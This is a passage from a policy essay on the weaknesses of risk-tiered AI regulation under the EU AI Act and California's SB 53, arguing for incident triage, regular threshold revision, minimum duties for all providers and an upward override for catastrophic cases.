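Drift errors go uncorrected unless some event triggers a review of the tier. The buried spillway at Ka Loko and the growth of Silicon Valley Bank should each have triggered one. Under Black and Baldwin's warehouse framework, a careful manager's departure would trigger an inspection.

Article 25 of the AI Act covers one common change. Whoever gives a low-tier system a new purpose that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The university that began to use an essay-feedback program to decide who passed would have to meet the provider's duties itself. The Omnibus spells out the help it can expect from the original company, including documentation, known limitations and access for testing. But the company owes none of this if it clearly specified, which could take only a sentence in its terms of service, that customers must not turn its product into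 a high-risk system. The university could then lack both the staff and the information to meet its duties.

The university also has to notice that its change of use has moved the program into the high-risk tier. Nobody will remind it, because the program's original tier had no file and no inspector. Products already on the market when the high-risk rules start are even harder to reclassify, because a change of use alone generally won't bring them under the rules.

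Incidents are a more visible trigger, but harmless systems can have them reported too. Suppose 1% of low-tier systems are hazardous. A hazardous system has a 20% chance of a reported serious incident in a year, and a harmless one has a 0.2% chance, perhaps because a user blames it for something it didn't cause. After one incident, the chance that the system is hazardous rises from 1% to about 50%. That would justify an urgent review, but not an automatic move to a higher tier, because about half of those moves would be wrong. A second, unrelated incident would raise the chance to 99%.

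This only works if somebody reports the incident and somebody else sorts the reports sensibly. The EU's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems and the most advanced models, so the provider of a minimal-tier application may not tell anyone when the application hurts people. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on California's SB 53, lists the triage of incident information among the design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It also says California should ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

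A good triage rule for AI would differ from one for factories. Officials should give more weight to what the system did than to the number of complaints, because a popular chatbot will attract many reports simply by having many users. They should also group reports by the underlying model. Odd failures at five small companies may look unrelated even though all five products run on the same model. When products share a model, an accident at one company is a reason to check the others. Officials should also consider near misses such as the Hugging Face intrusion, which injured nobody but revealed more about what the models could do than many incidents that had victims.

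AI software is updated too often for a full review each time. A provider could instead rerun a fixed set of tests after every update, with a human review only if the results changed markedly, the software gained the power to act on its own, or customers began to use it for something new. This would come close to re-inspecting the software after every change, which inspectors can't do for a hospital every time a surgeon leaves.

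### Regular revision of lists and thresholds

Revising the criteria addresses rule errors. It is the only one of the six remedies that could have put ammonium nitrate on the American safety lists before the explosion in West, Texas. Agencies tend to revise their criteria late. GAO's *Tax Administration* reports that in 2003 the IRS was still relying on a detailed study of taxpayers' compliance from the late 1980s while it carried out a new one. More than two decades later, GAO found that some of the risk scores in one of the IRS's audit programmes hadn't changed since 2001.

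Such delays would be far more damaging in AI. The IRS published its estimate of unpaid tax for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, six years after the last year it covered. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of more than 46,000 over those six years. That rate is unlikely to hold for so long, but even one year's delay would be a problem for a compute threshold.

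The EU has better legal machinery than California for updating its rules. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, remove them, and change the compute threshold for general-purpose models through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes each year but gives no agency the power to make them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that this would be a serious flaw in a federal law. It accepts that California's legislature, which passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, could probably keep up, but points out that Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree on the change.

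Giving an agency this power would shift decisions away from legislators, who answer to voters for them. Baldwin and Black argue that deciding which risks deserve priority is unavoidably political. They don't oppose risk-based regulation, but their argument is a reason not to let a formula update the tiers by itself. Frequent revision would also make the tiers less predictable for companies than a fixed list. A yearly decision on a fixed date, with published reasons and time to adapt, would preserve most of that predictability.

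Revising the tiers can tighten or loosen the rules. The Omnibus banned nudification apps but also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Both changes may be right, but businesses in the high tier know what it costs them and can lobby to leave it, while people harmed by low-tier systems often don't know which system harmed them. Random checks would give the Commission evidence from people who aren't seeking a change to the tiers.

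### Minimum duties for every tier

A regulator will never find every hazard in the low tier, but it could make each misclassification less serious by requiring a little from every provider. The AI Act had one duty of this kind, to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but needn't guarantee any particular level. The EU reasoned that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and added to the burden on smaller ones.

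That is a small loss, because the duty wouldn't have obliged anyone to count poisonings, though a well-trained employee at the company behind the mushroom app might have thought harder about death caps. A more useful minimum would be a short public entry with the product's name, purpose and underlying model, a working address for complaints, and a duty to report any death or serious injury. Inspectors could then sample products from the entries and look again at any product when a report gave them reason to.

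Such duties have to be cheap, because nearly all the systems they cover are harmless. In the example with 8,930 low-tier systems, 20 of them hazardous, minimum duties that cost €200 per system would total about €1.8 million, or €89,000 per hazardous system. At €5,000 per system, the total would be about €45 million, or €2.2 million per hazardous system. The €200 duties could be well worth paying for if they helped to prevent a few deaths, but the €5,000 duties would be hard to defend, especially since some providers of the 20 hazardous systems would ignore them or fill in the form without thinking.

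California already has a modest version of this, since it requires a short transparency report from smaller frontier developers, but developers below its compute threshold have no duties under the law.

### An upward override for severe worst cases

An upward override puts a system in a high tier if its failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure seems. It is meant to correct the rule error that Cox's matrices make almost inevitable, in which an improbable disaster gets the lowest rating. It also protects against optimistic estimates of a probability that nobody can check.

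Dam regulators already rate hazard by the consequences of a breach, ignoring how likely one is. Officials can get the consequences wrong too, as Ka Loko shows, but consequences are easier to check than likelihood because an engineer can model where the water would go. Northern Rock is a better argument for an override. Its regulator gave it the lightest supervision, which a rule against doing so for any high-impact bank would have prevented.

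The AI Act now has something similar for products. Even under the narrower definition of a safety component, any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies as one. The clause doesn't mention probability. It probably keeps the gas boiler's software in the high-risk tier, although the preamble gives more weight to the provider's intent. It doesn't cover the mushroom app, which isn't part of a regulated product. For general-purpose models, the Commission's power to designate a model below the compute threshold could serve as an override if officials used it that way.

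An override needs a strict test, or it would put almost every system in the high tier. It could require potential harm on the scale of SB 53's catastrophic risk and some evidence, beyond fictional scenarios, that the system can do what the disaster requires. A successful simulated attack on a power network would count. The provider could move its system out of the high tier by making the disaster impossible, for instance by removing the system's access to the network, but not by arguing that the disaster was improbable.

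A legislature still has to consider probability when it decides whether to adopt the override. Suppose the override would apply to 50 low-tier systems and cost €100,000 a year for each, or €5 million in total. On expected loss alone, that is justified if the extra duties reduce the annual chance of a €5 billion disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a reduction, but the legislature has to judge it only once, in public, whereas without an override hundreds of providers make that judgement privately about their own products.

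### The cost of caution

Most of these remedies would move more systems into higher tiers or give more people work to do, and critics of the AI Act already think it demands too much. They have a point about small developers. If the high-risk duties cost €100,000, that is 10% of revenue for a start-up earning €1 million, but 0.01% for a company earning €1 billion. When the start-up's product is harmless, the spending makes no one safer and may keep a useful product off the market. The EU conceded in the Omnibus that compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

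Over-classification also takes up regulators' time. In the earlier example, 990 of the 1,070 systems in the high tier were harmless. If an official needs five days to review each file, the harmless ones take 4,950 days, or more than a year's work for 22 people. Those officials can't spend that time looking for the 20 hazards in the low tier. Agencies can also lose staff quickly. The IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff in a year and put new audits in its small-business division on hold from March to September 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026).

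One remedy is to reduce the compliance costs of a wrongly high rating for the companies least able to afford them. The Omnibus lets smaller companies use simplified forms for technical documentation and requires quality management efforts to be proportionate to a provider's size. These companies must still achieve the level of protection the Act requires, which is essential because a company with ten employees can release a dangerous product. Exempting all companies below a certain size would also help harmless start-ups, but it would exempt hazardous ones too.

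The Carnegie report treats the choice of which companies to cover as another basic decision in carrying out a law like SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by letting the largest developers design their own safeguards while giving the state ways to verify what they say. That is reasonable for the companies the law covers, but the state learns almost nothing about a developer it doesn't cover, including whether that developer should have been covered.

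Defenders of tiers can fairly reply that treating every AI system alike would be worse, because a regulator would either impose heavy paperwork on spam filters or require only a label on hiring software. The cheaper remedies can be used without giving up tiers. With a small staff, an authority could start by keeping a short register, reading a few hundred randomly chosen assessments a year and grouping incident reports by model. It would find out fairly soon whether the more expensive remedies were necessary.
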